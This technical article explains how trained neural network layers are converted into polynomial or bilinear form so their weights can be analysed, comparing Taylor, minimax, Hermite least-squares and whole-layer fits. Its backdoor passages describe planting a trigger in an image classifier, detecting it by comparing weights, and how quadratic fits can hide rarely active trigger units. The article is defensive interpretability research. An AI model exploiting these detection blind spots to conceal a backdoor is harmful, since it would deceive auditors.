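# Converting trained neural networks into polynomial or bilinear form for analysis

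## What polynomial and bilinear form are, and why convert a trained network

A neural network passes an input vector through a series of layers, each with weights, which are numbers set by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those weights compute. This is far easier when the layers only add and multiply, because the whole network is then a polynomial in its inputs. A polynomial is a sum of terms, each of which is a coefficient times a product of inputs. Its *degree* is the largest number of input factors in any one term, so 3x₁x₂ + x₁ has degree two. Linear algebra describes degree-one functions completely and degree-two functions nearly as well.

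The language models in wide use are not polynomials. *Post-hoc conversion* changes a trained network into polynomial form, or into the degree-two form known as bilinear, so that an analyst can study the weights directly. However, the converted network differs somewhat from the original, which is the one the analyst wants to understand.

### MLP layers, gated layers and bilinear layers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which work on each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, as Sharkey notes in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), and most work on conversion concerns them. An MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix U, applies an activation function σ to each of the resulting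 numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix D:

MLP(x) = D σ(Ux)

The numbers in the middle are the layer's hidden units. An activation function is a nonlinear function of one variable. ReLU, the simplest in common use, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU and Swish are smooth curves of roughly the same shape. Swish multiplies a number z by sigmoid(z), an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

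A gated linear unit, or GLU, has a third matrix, G. The layer computes two linear projections of the input, passes one of them through an activation function, and multiplies the two together entry by entry (the symbol ⊙) before the final matrix:

GLU(x) = D((Ux) ⊙ σ(Gx))

With Swish in the place of σ, the layer is a SwiGLU. Without any activation function, what remains is a bilinear layer:

Bilinear(x) = D((Ux) ⊙ (Gx))

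The bilinear layer predates the transformer. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) credits Yann Dauphin and colleagues with the GLU and with the suggestion of leaving out the activation. They attributed the bilinear layer to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. The layer multiplies two branches that are each linear in x, so it can compute nonlinear functions of x without an activation.

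The activation function prevents anyone from reading what an MLP layer computes directly off its weights. Sharkey shows why by rewriting σ(Ux) as m(x) ⊙ (Ux), where the "modifier vector" m(x) has one entry for each hidden unit, equal to the unit's value after the activation function divided by its value before. For ReLU, each entry is one if the unit is on and zero if it is off. If an analyst knew m(x), the layer would be an ordinary matrix product. But the only general way to find m(x) is to run the input through the layer, which relies on the same nonlinearity the analyst is trying to explain. A ReLU layer with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with a different matrix. Smooth activation functions are no easier to analyze, because their power series have infinitely many terms and multiply inputs together in products of unlimited length.

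In a bilinear layer, the modifier vector is Gx, a linear function of the input that can be read in full from the matrix G without running any examples.

### How to read a bilinear layer

Take one output, yₖ. Hidden unit h multiplies two numbers, uₕ·x and gₕ·x, where uₕ and gₕ are row h of U and row h of G. The output is a weighted sum of these products, and a little rearranging puts the input on the outside and the weights on the inside:

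yₖ = Σₕ Dₖₕ (uₕ·x)(gₕ·x) = xᵀ (Σₕ Dₖₕ uₕgₕᵀ) x

The matrix in brackets has one entry for every pair of inputs. Half of what it holds is redundant, because x appears on both sides. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one (a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A), and the antisymmetric part always contributes nothing: xᵀAx is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, which is −xᵀAx, and only zero equals its own negative. That leaves the symmetric part, which is the *interaction matrix*:

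Qₖ = ½ Σₕ Dₖₕ (uₕgₕᵀ + gₕuₕᵀ), with yₖ = xᵀQₖx

A diagonal entry of an interaction matrix is the coefficient on the square of one input. An off-diagonal entry appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal, so the coefficient on xᵢxⱼ is twice the entry. To study a combination of outputs, such as the score for "true" minus the score for "false", an analyst takes the same combination of their interaction matrices.

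The symmetric form also shows whether two layers compute the same function. Layers with quite different weights can do so; exchanging U and G, for example, doesn't change the output. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point to a classical result, the polarisation isomorphism, by which two such layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric parts are equal. So Q depends only on the function the layer computes, not on which of the equivalent sets of weights training produced.

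Biases, the constants that many layers add after a matrix multiplication, fit in without much trouble. With a bias b on one branch and c on the other, the product expands to

(Ux + b) ⊙ (Gx + c) = (Ux) ⊙ (Gx) + c ⊙ (Ux) + b ⊙ (Gx) + b ⊙ c

The two biases in a bilinear layer add both linear and constant terms, whereas a bias in an ordinary layer only adds a shift. With enough hidden units, the bilinear layer can therefore represent any polynomial of degree two. Appending a constant 1 to the input allows a single interaction matrix to hold all the terms. The matrix gains a row and a column for the linear coefficients, and the entry where they meet holds the constant.

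A matrix of pairwise weights is exact, but for an input of any size no one can take it in by eye. Eigendecomposition makes it readable. Since Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem guarantees perpendicular unit vectors vᵢ (the eigenvectors) and real numbers λᵢ (the eigenvalues) such that Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ. Put this into xᵀQx and the output becomes

y = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, squares the result and scales it. There are no cross terms, so an analyst can study the directions one at a time. Keeping only the few with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the closest approximation to Q of that rank. That approximation may not be the most accurate on real data, because a direction with a large eigenvalue contributes nothing if actual inputs never point along it. Squaring also removes the sign of vᵢ·x, so a pattern and the same pattern with every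 sign flipped have the same effect.

The smallest interesting case is a layer that multiplies its two inputs, y = x₁x₂. One hidden unit suffices, with u = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1). The raw matrix ugᵀ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its symmetric part is

Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]]

This matrix has eigenvalue +½ with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and eigenvalue −½ with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. The formula then gives

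x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

If only x₁ is active, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both inputs equal 1, the second square is zero and the output is 1. This is therefore an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1, and its signature is a pair of eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. The same identity holds for every hidden unit in a bilinear layer, with u·x and g·x in place of x₁ and x₂.

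### What the method has found in models trained bilinear

Conversion is useful only if the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer are meaningful, and the main evidence that they are comes from models trained with bilinear layers from the start. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small image classifier with one such layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and computed an interaction matrix for each digit's output. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were non-negligible. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors mostly match strokes that are evidence against a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and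 separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

Those pictures depend partly on how the classifier was trained. Without random noise on the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. These eigenvectors are still useful, because the overfitting was real and they revealed it in the weights. Pearce and colleagues used the edge pattern to build a mask by hand, without any optimisation, that makes the classifier misread digits.

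Their language example is closer to what a safety analyst would want. They trained a 6-layer model of about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories, then looked for the computation behind a feature that is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. A *feature* is a direction in the model's internal activity that seems to stand for one concept. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to break activity into a few such directions at a time. The feature's interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which is almost the AND gate worked out above. A sentiment feature alone excites both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive contribution is larger. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had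 a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, or 0.76 when they counted only the inputs on which the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also checked many features in bilinear models of up to 335 million parameters, and for most features two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the feature was active. However, that result depends on the autoencoders. When they trained an autoencoder sixteen times longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. In a deep model, then, an analyst can read how features combine from the weights but still needs data to identify the features.

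Comparing weights can also reveal changes that test data miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear classifier of house-number photographs, to make it label any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The attack worked 96% of the time and left accuracy on clean images at 81%. They then compared versions of the model from before and after the attack. They scored each comparison method by how much more similar two versions from the same side of the attack looked than two from opposite sides. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of only 0.09, so the change was barely visible. Comparing the symmetrised weights gave 0.24, or 0.43 for just the part that produces the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the largest gap, 0.62, but only someone who already knows the trigger can run that test. The weight comparison requires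 a clean earlier version of the model, which an outsider may well not have.

All of these models are small, and most of the clearest results come from a single layer. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the analysis to stacks of bilinear layers, again on small models, but acknowledges that interactions across many layers will be harder to interpret. This is partly because each bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so two stacked layers give a polynomial of degree four and ten give one of degree 1,024.

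### Why not simply train bilinear models?

Developers could build models with bilinear layers from the start. The loss in performance seems modest, since *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports nearly equal results for bilinear and SwiGLU layers at about 500 million parameters. But developers have not done so. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated layer and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. In the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) conclude that a bilinear version of such a model has to be trained from scratch. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, that would mean replacing all 32 gated layers and repeating the pre-training.

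An academic group or an auditor with a downloaded copy of the weights has neither the training data nor the computing budget to retrain the model with bilinear layers. Even if the developer retrained it, the result would be a second model with its own quirks, perhaps without the backdoor or unwanted behavior that prompted the inquiry. In 2023, Stephen Casper published a puzzle in which researchers had to recover the secret labelling rule of a given image classifier. Pearce and colleagues' method did not work on that classifier's architecture, so they trained a bilinear classifier on the same task and read the rule from that. One large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the target image. Training a new model in this way can answer questions about the task, but studying a particular network requires starting from that network's weights, which post-hoc conversion attempts to do.

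Tarasov and colleagues calculate that the full table of interactions for one layer of a bilinear Llama 3 8B would have about 69 billion entries, but an analyst rarely needs all of it at once. The interaction matrix for one chosen output direction has 4,096 rows and columns, so it is small enough for an ordinary computer to decompose.

### Two senses of faithfulness

Findings from a converted network are, strictly, about that network. How far they apply to the original depends on how the two networks agree, which they can do in two rather different ways.

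*Behavioural faithfulness* is agreement in outputs on a stated set of inputs. It is easy to measure but always depends on which inputs are chosen. For example, the classifier with the planted backdoor agrees closely with its clean predecessor on inputs that don't contain a diamond. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is agreement in the internal steps that produce the outputs, so that the same intervention has the same effect in both networks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, draws a comparison with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs may give different outputs on unfamiliar ones, which are often the reason for studying a network's internals.

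Behavioural faithfulness on every input does not guarantee agreement under intervention, as two bilinear layers that compute the product x₁x₂ show. One uses a single hidden unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂. The other uses two hidden units, (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and takes a quarter of their difference. The layers have the same interaction matrices and give the same output on every input. On the input (1, 0), the correct output is 0. The first layer still returns 0 when its only hidden unit is switched off, but the second returns ¼ when its (x₁ − x₂)² unit is switched off.

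These two layers differ in their hidden units but pass the same output to the next layer. For a single layer, that output seems to me to be all that matters, so a claim of mechanistic faithfulness has to state the level at which it compares the steps. The argument is much weaker across several layers, because an approximation can match the final output while using different intermediate steps. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that exactly reproduces the original's outputs on a given prompt, because they add correction terms for whatever the approximation misses. They still warn that it may use different mechanisms, and they test for this by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing the responses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the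 approximation matched the behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

### Converting the network or building a stand-in

An analyst can use an approximation to replace part of a network or to study the network from outside. In a conversion, polynomial layers replace the original ones, and the analyst studies the resulting network, which runs by itself. The alternative is to leave the original alone and build an analysable stand-in beside it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues did this with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Run on its own, their best stand-in for an 18-layer model agreed with it on the most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. That would be a poor result for a conversion, but it is more tolerable in a stand-in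 because the original is still there to supply corrections and to check each hypothesis against. The distinction is not sharp, since an analyst can put the same fitted polynomial into the network or keep it alongside.

The routes differ mainly in how much of the original network they keep. The most conservative keeps every weight and replaces only the activation function with a polynomial that approximates it over some range of values. Another fits a single polynomial to an entire MLP layer, using a formula that gives the best coefficients for an assumed distribution of inputs. A SwiGLU layer is bilinear apart from its Swish, so a third route gradually removes the Swish during a short period of further training while the weights adjust. Distillation keeps none of the weights and trains a new polynomial network to imitate the original's outputs. Transcoders and similar replacement layers are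 not polynomial, but their parts are easier for people to name. Attention and normalisation (the step that rescales activity between layers) need separate treatment because they also contain non-polynomial operations, although bilinear forms of attention exist. The evidence for these routes is uneven, and for several it comes from one experiment or only from small models.

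## Replacing an activation function with a polynomial

Suppose that an analyst keeps every weight of an MLP layer and replaces the activation function σ(z) of each hidden unit h with a quadratic, αₕz² + βₕz + γₕ, that is close to it over the values the unit receives. Every output of the layer is then quadratic in x, and the interaction matrix of output k is

Qₖ = Σₕ Dₖₕ αₕ uₕuₕᵀ

An analyst can decompose this matrix into eigenvectors just as in a bilinear layer, but only if the approximant has degree two. A SwiGLU layer multiplies the activated branch by a second, linear branch, so replacing Swish with a quadratic would give degree three. Only a straight line would keep the layer at degree two.

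Much of the practical experience with this substitution comes from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but most schemes allow little besides addition and multiplication, so engineers have to replace every activation function with a polynomial. They can use polynomials of high degree. *MOAI* (2026), a design for running encrypted transformers, uses one of degree 23 for the tanh function in a common formula for GELU. An analyst who wants an interaction matrix can choose only three coefficients per unit, so the method of choosing them matters a great deal.

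### Taylor expansion

Of the three coefficients, the linear one is often known in advance. *SPA* (2026) points out that GELU and Swish satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. ReLU does too. The odd part of each function is therefore exactly z/2, and only the even part needs approximating. This is why the term 0.5z appears in every fit below that is centred on zero.

A Taylor expansion matches a function's value and first few derivatives at a single point. For GELU at zero, the quadratic expansion is 0.399z² + 0.5z. It is very accurate near zero but poor further out. At z = 3 it gives 5.1, while GELU gives 3.0. Adding terms does not always help. Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj (2020) note in *AMITE* that the Taylor series of tanh around zero is valid only for inputs smaller than π/2 in absolute value. For larger inputs, adding terms makes the approximation worse.

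ReLU is a harder case because it has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Its Taylor expansion around any other point is 0 or z. In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) used z/2 as the nearest equivalent to an expansion at zero, and substituted it for ReLU in trained image classifiers without retraining them. This makes each network linear. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.3% for a two-layer MLP that classifies handwritten digits. For LeNet, a five-layer network, it fell from 99.3% to 9.8%, which is about chance level.

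### Minimax fits

A minimax fit is the polynomial of a given degree whose largest error on an interval is as small as possible. As Woo, Ryu and Kim (2026) describe in *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption*, the error of the best polynomial of degree n reaches its maximum size at n + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm uses this property to compute the fit. It starts with a guess at these points and solves for the polynomial whose errors there are equal in size and alternate in sign. It then moves the points to where the error is largest and repeats until they settle. Truncating a series of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family of oscillating polynomials, takes less computation and gives nearly the same result.

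For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error is ½z² + ½z + 1/16. The error reaches its maximum size of 1/16 at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, with alternating signs. On a wider interval from −t to t, the best quadratic is z²/(2t) + z/2 + t/16, with a maximum error of t/16. Woo and colleagues prove that, for polynomials of every degree, ReLU's minimax error grows in proportion to the width of the interval.

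The guarantee holds only on the fitted interval. Every non-constant polynomial grows without bound, and a high-degree one grows very fast. Woo and colleagues fitted a degree-14 polynomial to ReLU between −1 and 1. It is accurate there, but at z = 1.5 its error is about 4,090.

Engineers usually set the interval by running sample data through the network and recording the range of values. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, show that other inputs can easily produce values outside that range. They set the ranges for a digit classifier using MNIST and then gave it digits from USPS, another standard collection. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% pushed some unit outside its range. For one classifier of colour photographs, they could make 46.7% of test images do the same with small rotations and a little noise. In the encrypted setting, such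 an input typically produces an unusable output. An analyst working with unencrypted numbers would see the values grow very large, but the converted network would be just as wrong.

A very wide interval avoids the explosion but makes the polynomial less accurate in the middle, where most of the data are. Suppose ReLU's inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The minimax quadratic for the interval from −3 to 3 then explains 95.5% of the variance in ReLU's output. The one for −10 to 10 explains only 61%, which is less than the best straight line does. Woo and colleagues therefore choose the interval that gives the smallest average squared error for the expected inputs. With degree 15 and standard Gaussian inputs, the best interval for ReLU is about −3.2 to 3.2, assuming an ideal clipping step that moves any input outside the interval to the nearest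 endpoint. Clipping isn't a polynomial operation either, so they approximate it with a chain of cubic polynomials. This is practical in cryptography, but it would multiply the degree far beyond what an analyst could read.

### Least squares and Hermite polynomials

If the aim is a small average error, it is simpler to minimise that directly. A least-squares fit does so, and the average depends on how the inputs are distributed. When they are Gaussian, the answer comes from the Hermite polynomials, of which the first few are

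He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z

Under a standard Gaussian, the average product of any two different ones is zero. Each coefficient of the fit can therefore be computed separately, as an average over the Gaussian:

σ(z) = Σₖ (cₖ/k!) Heₖ(z), with cₖ = E[σ(z) Heₖ(z)]

Stopping this series at degree n gives the polynomial of degree n with the smallest mean squared error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where they use such series to predict the average output of random networks. Each term after the constant separately adds cₖ²/k! to the variance of σ(z), where k is the term's degree.

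How well a quadratic approximates GELU depends heavily on the fitting criterion. The least-squares quadratic under a standard Gaussian is 0.212z² + 0.5z + 0.071, which explains 98.2% of the variance. The Taylor quadratic explains 74.0%, barely more than the 72.3% explained by a straight line. The two quadratics have the same linear term, but the Taylor quadratic matches GELU's curvature at z = 0, where GELU bends most.

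Least squares controls only the average error, so it gives no guarantee for any particular input. Its polynomial also grows without bound, and the fit is only as good as the assumed distribution. Garimella and colleagues tried a simpler version that weights all values in an interval equally, and used an automatic search to choose the interval and a degree between 2 and 9. LeNet kept 99.1% accuracy. VGG16, a deeper network for colour photographs, fell from 92.8% to 13.3%, largely because values grew from layer to layer until they overflowed. On images that did not cause overflow, it reached 87.6%. ResNet32, another deep network, lost only about one percentage point on the same photographs, so depth alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost.

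*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) applies the same least-squares criterion to a layer's outputs instead of to a single activation function.

### ReLU under a standard Gaussian

For ReLU the coefficients are simple. Write φ(z) for the standard Gaussian density, so that φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Then c₀ = φ(0), c₁ = ½ and c₂ = φ(0), and the best quadratic is

0.399 + 0.5z + (0.399/2)(z² − 1) ≈ 0.199z² + 0.5z + 0.199

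The variance of ReLU's output is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The linear term accounts for c₁² = 0.25 of this, or 73.3%. The quadratic term accounts for c₂²/2 ≈ 0.080, which brings the explained variance to 96.7%.

This fit is good on average, but its errors are uneven. At the kink, z = 0, the quadratic gives 0.2 instead of 0. It dips below zero for moderately negative inputs, which ReLU never does, and then turns upward again. At z = −3, where ReLU outputs 0, the quadratic gives 0.49. At z = 10 it gives 25 instead of 10, though a true standard Gaussian would almost never produce an input that large.

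Raising the degree improves the fit slowly because ReLU has a kink at zero. A cubic is no better than a quadratic here, because ReLU's odd coefficients are zero from degree three onward. Degree four explains 98.6% of the variance. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) gives the rate at which the even coefficients shrink, which implies that reducing the unexplained variance tenfold takes a degree between four and five times as high. Sigmoid functions are smooth and need far lower degrees for the same accuracy. Kern and colleagues prove that networks with GELU likewise have asymptotically smaller approximation errors than networks with ReLU.

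### Rarely active neurons

The 96.7% applies to a unit that is on half of the time. Many units are on much less often, because their input to the activation function is typically well below zero. If the input is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, the unit computes s·ReLU(z − a), where z is a standard Gaussian and a = −μ/s. The threshold a alone therefore determines how well a polynomial fits.

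Let p be the probability that z exceeds a, which is how often the unit is active. The Hermite coefficients of a ReLU with a bias, which *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) derives, give the following:

mean: m = φ(a) − a·p

variance: V = (1 + a²)p − a·φ(a) − m²

share explained by the linear term: p²/V

share added by the quadratic term: φ(a)²/(2V)

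The last two formulas hold because, for a Gaussian input, c₁ is the function's average slope and c₂ is its average curvature. The slope of ReLU(z − a) is 1 when the unit is on and 0 otherwise, so its average is p, the probability that the unit is on. The function curves only at the kink, z = a, so its average curvature is the density of inputs there, φ(a).

| Threshold a | Share of inputs on which the unit is active | Variance explained by the best straight line | By the best quadratic | By the best polynomial of degree four |
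|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.3% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 34.7% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 7.3% |

A quadratic conversion loses about two thirds of the variance of a unit with a threshold of 2, and practically all of it at a threshold of 4. The quadratic share has φ(a)² in its numerator, while the variance in its denominator shrinks only about as fast as φ(a), so the share falls toward zero as the threshold rises. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) states that, in general, a ReLU's correlation with low-degree polynomials falls as its threshold rises.

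For a threshold of 2, the best quadratic is 0.027z² + 0.023z − 0.019. At z = 3, the original unit outputs 1 and the quadratic outputs 0.29. At z = −3, the original unit outputs 0 and the quadratic outputs 0.16. The original unit outputs zero on all but a few inputs, whereas the quadratic responds weakly to every input far from the centre, in either direction.

Explained variance for a whole layer can conceal this. The threshold-2 unit's output has about 60 times less variance than the threshold-0 unit's. In a layer with equal numbers of both, all independent and with equal output weights, a quadratic conversion would explain 95.7% of the output variance, only one percentage point less than if every unit had a threshold of 0. The rarely active units would also contribute very little to the interaction matrix, because the coefficient αₕ on uₕuₕᵀ (for inputs of unit standard deviation) falls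 from 0.199 at a threshold of 0 to 0.027 at 2 and 0.00007 at 4.

Real inputs to a unit are not exactly Gaussian, so these percentages are a better guide to the trend than to any particular neuron. The trend is worrying for safety work because a unit that responds only to a backdoor trigger would rarely be active on ordinary data, and a quadratic fitted to that data would flatten the unit's response. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a conversion has kept rare behaviour. An analyst could check how often each unit is active before converting the layer, and treat the rarely active ones separately.

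### NN2Poly: one polynomial for a whole network

Replacing the activation functions with polynomials turns a network into a composition of polynomial layers. In *NN2Poly*, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) expand this composition into one explicit polynomial in the original inputs for each output of a trained MLP. They have tabular data in mind, where statisticians are used to reading regression coefficients.

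The method works forward through the layers. Each unit in the first hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is a polynomial of degree one. NN2Poly replaces the activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero, so the unit's output is also a polynomial. A unit in the second layer receives a weighted sum of these polynomials, which is itself a polynomial, so the same step can be repeated through the final layer. In a classifier, the conversion usually stops just before the softmax, the function that turns the final scores into probabilities.

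The laborious part is collecting the coefficients. Suppose a unit receives the polynomial b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ and has activation function g. There are two ways for x₁x₂ to appear in the output. The linear Taylor term carries over b₁₂x₁x₂ directly, and the quadratic term multiplies b₁x₁ by b₂x₂. The new coefficient on x₁x₂ is therefore

g′(0)·b₁₂ + g″(0)·b₁b₂

For a longer product such as x₁²x₂x₄, the method must list every way of dividing the collection {1, 1, 2, 4} into groups, because each group corresponds to a term that may appear in the incoming polynomial. Each division contributes the product of its groups' coefficients, multiplied by a Taylor coefficient and by the number of orders in which the groups can occur. Since {2, 3, 3, 5} divides up in the same way as {1, 1, 2, 3}, Morala and colleagues save work by computing the list once for each such pattern and relabeling it.

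Cubic expansions in each of four hidden layers would give a polynomial of degree 81, so Morala and colleagues impose a maximum degree, usually 2 or 3, and discard every higher term at each layer. This doesn't change the lower-degree coefficients, because a product of low degree can only come from factors of low degree. But the truncated Taylor polynomial's coefficients aren't adjusted to make up for the missing higher terms, as those of a least-squares quadratic are.

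Even with the cap, a polynomial in many inputs has many terms. With 54 inputs, a degree-two polynomial has 1,540 terms and a degree-three polynomial has 29,260. With 4,096 inputs, the width of Llama 3 8B, a degree-three polynomial would have about 11.5 billion terms for each output. Morala and colleagues leave images and other high-dimensional data to future work.

### Constrained training

NN2Poly relies on the inputs to every activation function staying close to zero, where the Taylor expansion is accurate. Morala and colleagues keep them there during training by scaling the network's inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and forcing the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit, including its bias, to add up to 1. The sum that reaches a first-layer unit then can't exceed 1 in absolute value. Since tanh outputs also lie between −1 and 1, the same bound holds in every later hidden layer.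 This bound is below π/2, the radius of convergence of the Taylor series of tanh around zero.

The experiments compared a network trained with the constraint to one trained without it, using data generated from the formula 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. Both networks had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The polynomial closely matched the predictions of the constrained network but not those of the unconstrained one, where the values entering the units spread out in the deeper layers. Across ten constrained networks, the two largest average coefficients belonged to x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the formula. However, the constraint made the networks learn more slowly. In further simulations, constrained networks with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU) were easy to convert but had trouble learning the data.

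The polynomials agreed closely with the networks on real data. On the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows and is used to predict house values, polynomials of degree three closely followed the networks' predictions. The number of rooms had one of the largest positive coefficients, and the crime rate had one of the largest negative ones. The larger test used Covertype, where a network assigns one of seven forest types to each of 581,012 patches of land. The polynomial chose the same type as the network on 99.3% of the test cases with degree one or two, but on only 95.3% with degree three. Morala and colleagues explain that a higher-order Taylor expansion may be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. A least-squares fit would not have this problem on the distribution used for fitting, because a cubic can always fit at least as well as a quadratic.

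The success with degree one deserves some suspicion, because the Covertype network had little nonlinear computation to convert. A linear function reproduced its choices almost perfectly, so the network was itself close to linear in the respects that determine those choices. Keeping the inputs to tanh small would tend to make a network this way, since tanh is nearly linear around zero. The polynomial still helped find a fault. Its coefficient on elevation for aspen forest had the wrong sign, and the network had failed to learn that class, since it never predicted aspen for any patch.

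Anyone can apply NN2Poly's formulas to an existing MLP, but the Taylor expansions are only assured to hold if the network was trained with constraints, so the method is not fully post-hoc. An auditor whose model was trained without them has no such assurance, and the unconstrained network in the comparison shows that the expansions can fail even with three inputs.

### AMITE: a polynomial with an exact error formula

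AMITE, an expansion developed by Sanchirico and colleagues, avoids this requirement by letting the user choose the range first. It expresses the activation function as an integral over sine or cosine waves of all frequencies and replaces each wave with a truncated Taylor series. The truncated series is inaccurate for high-frequency waves, so the method cuts off the integral at the highest frequency for which the series is still accurate over the chosen range. The result is an ordinary polynomial with exact formulas for its coefficients. The parts omitted from the series and the integral are also known exactly, which gives a formula for the error at every input. The method works for ReLU despite the kink because it never differentiates ReLU.

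An analyst can use an exact error formula to bound how far the polynomial differs from the original function, which is not possible with a sampled test or an average error. Sanchirico and colleagues used such a formula to calculate guaranteed output ranges for networks of three to seven layers. They also compared polynomial coefficients to detect altered weights in networks with a single hidden layer. However, the networks in both experiments had at most a few inputs. Computing the coefficients required up to 450 digits of precision, and their example polynomial for ReLU between −20 and 20 has degree 50. These experiments provide no evidence that the method would give a readable quadratic for a layer of a language model.

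## The best-fitting polynomial for a whole MLP layer

Belrose and Rigg look for the polynomial of a chosen degree in the input x that has the smallest mean squared error over the outputs of the whole MLP layer. Replacing activation functions one at a time does not guarantee this best fit, because the hidden units share inputs and their errors may reinforce or cancel each other when the output weights combine them. If x is Gaussian, exact formulas give the coefficients from the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs, so the analyst needs no training run and no other data. Belrose and Rigg's library, polyapprox, computes these polynomials for MLP layers and GLUs.

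The Gaussian assumption makes the integrals tractable, but Belrose and Rigg also defend it on principle. Sparse autoencoders learn from data, and it is hard to tell how much the features they find reflect the model and how much they reflect the data. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes nothing else about the inputs. A polynomial fitted to it therefore cannot pick up patterns in a dataset beyond its mean and covariance.

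### The best linear fit

Let the layer be f(x) = Dσ(Ux + b), where x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix C. (An output bias would only add a constant.) The input to hidden unit h is zₕ = uₕ·x + bₕ, where uₕ is row h of U. Since zₕ is a linear function of x, it is also Gaussian, with mean mₕ = uₕ·μ + bₕ and variance sₕ² = uₕᵀCuₕ.

Finding the linear function Bx + a closest to f is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the textbook solution

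B = Cov[f(x), x] C⁻¹ and a = E[f(x)] − Bμ

A statistician would normally estimate these covariances from samples. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, makes that unnecessary. For any reasonably well-behaved function g of a Gaussian x,

Cov[x, g(x)] = C E[∇g(x)]

The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of a Gaussian density is the density itself times a linear function of x. The gradient of σ(zₕ) is σ′(zₕ)uₕ, so the covariance between x and the unit's output is E[σ′(zₕ)]Cuₕ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ removes the C, and adding up the units gives

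B = D diag(E[σ′(z₁)], E[σ′(z₂)], …) U

In other words, the best linear fit replaces each activation function with a straight line that has the function's average slope over the inputs its unit receives. For ReLU this slope is the probability that the unit is on, Φ(mₕ/sₕ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For GELU it is

Φ(r) + mₕφ(r)/(1 + sₕ²)^(3/2), with r = mₕ/√(1 + sₕ²)

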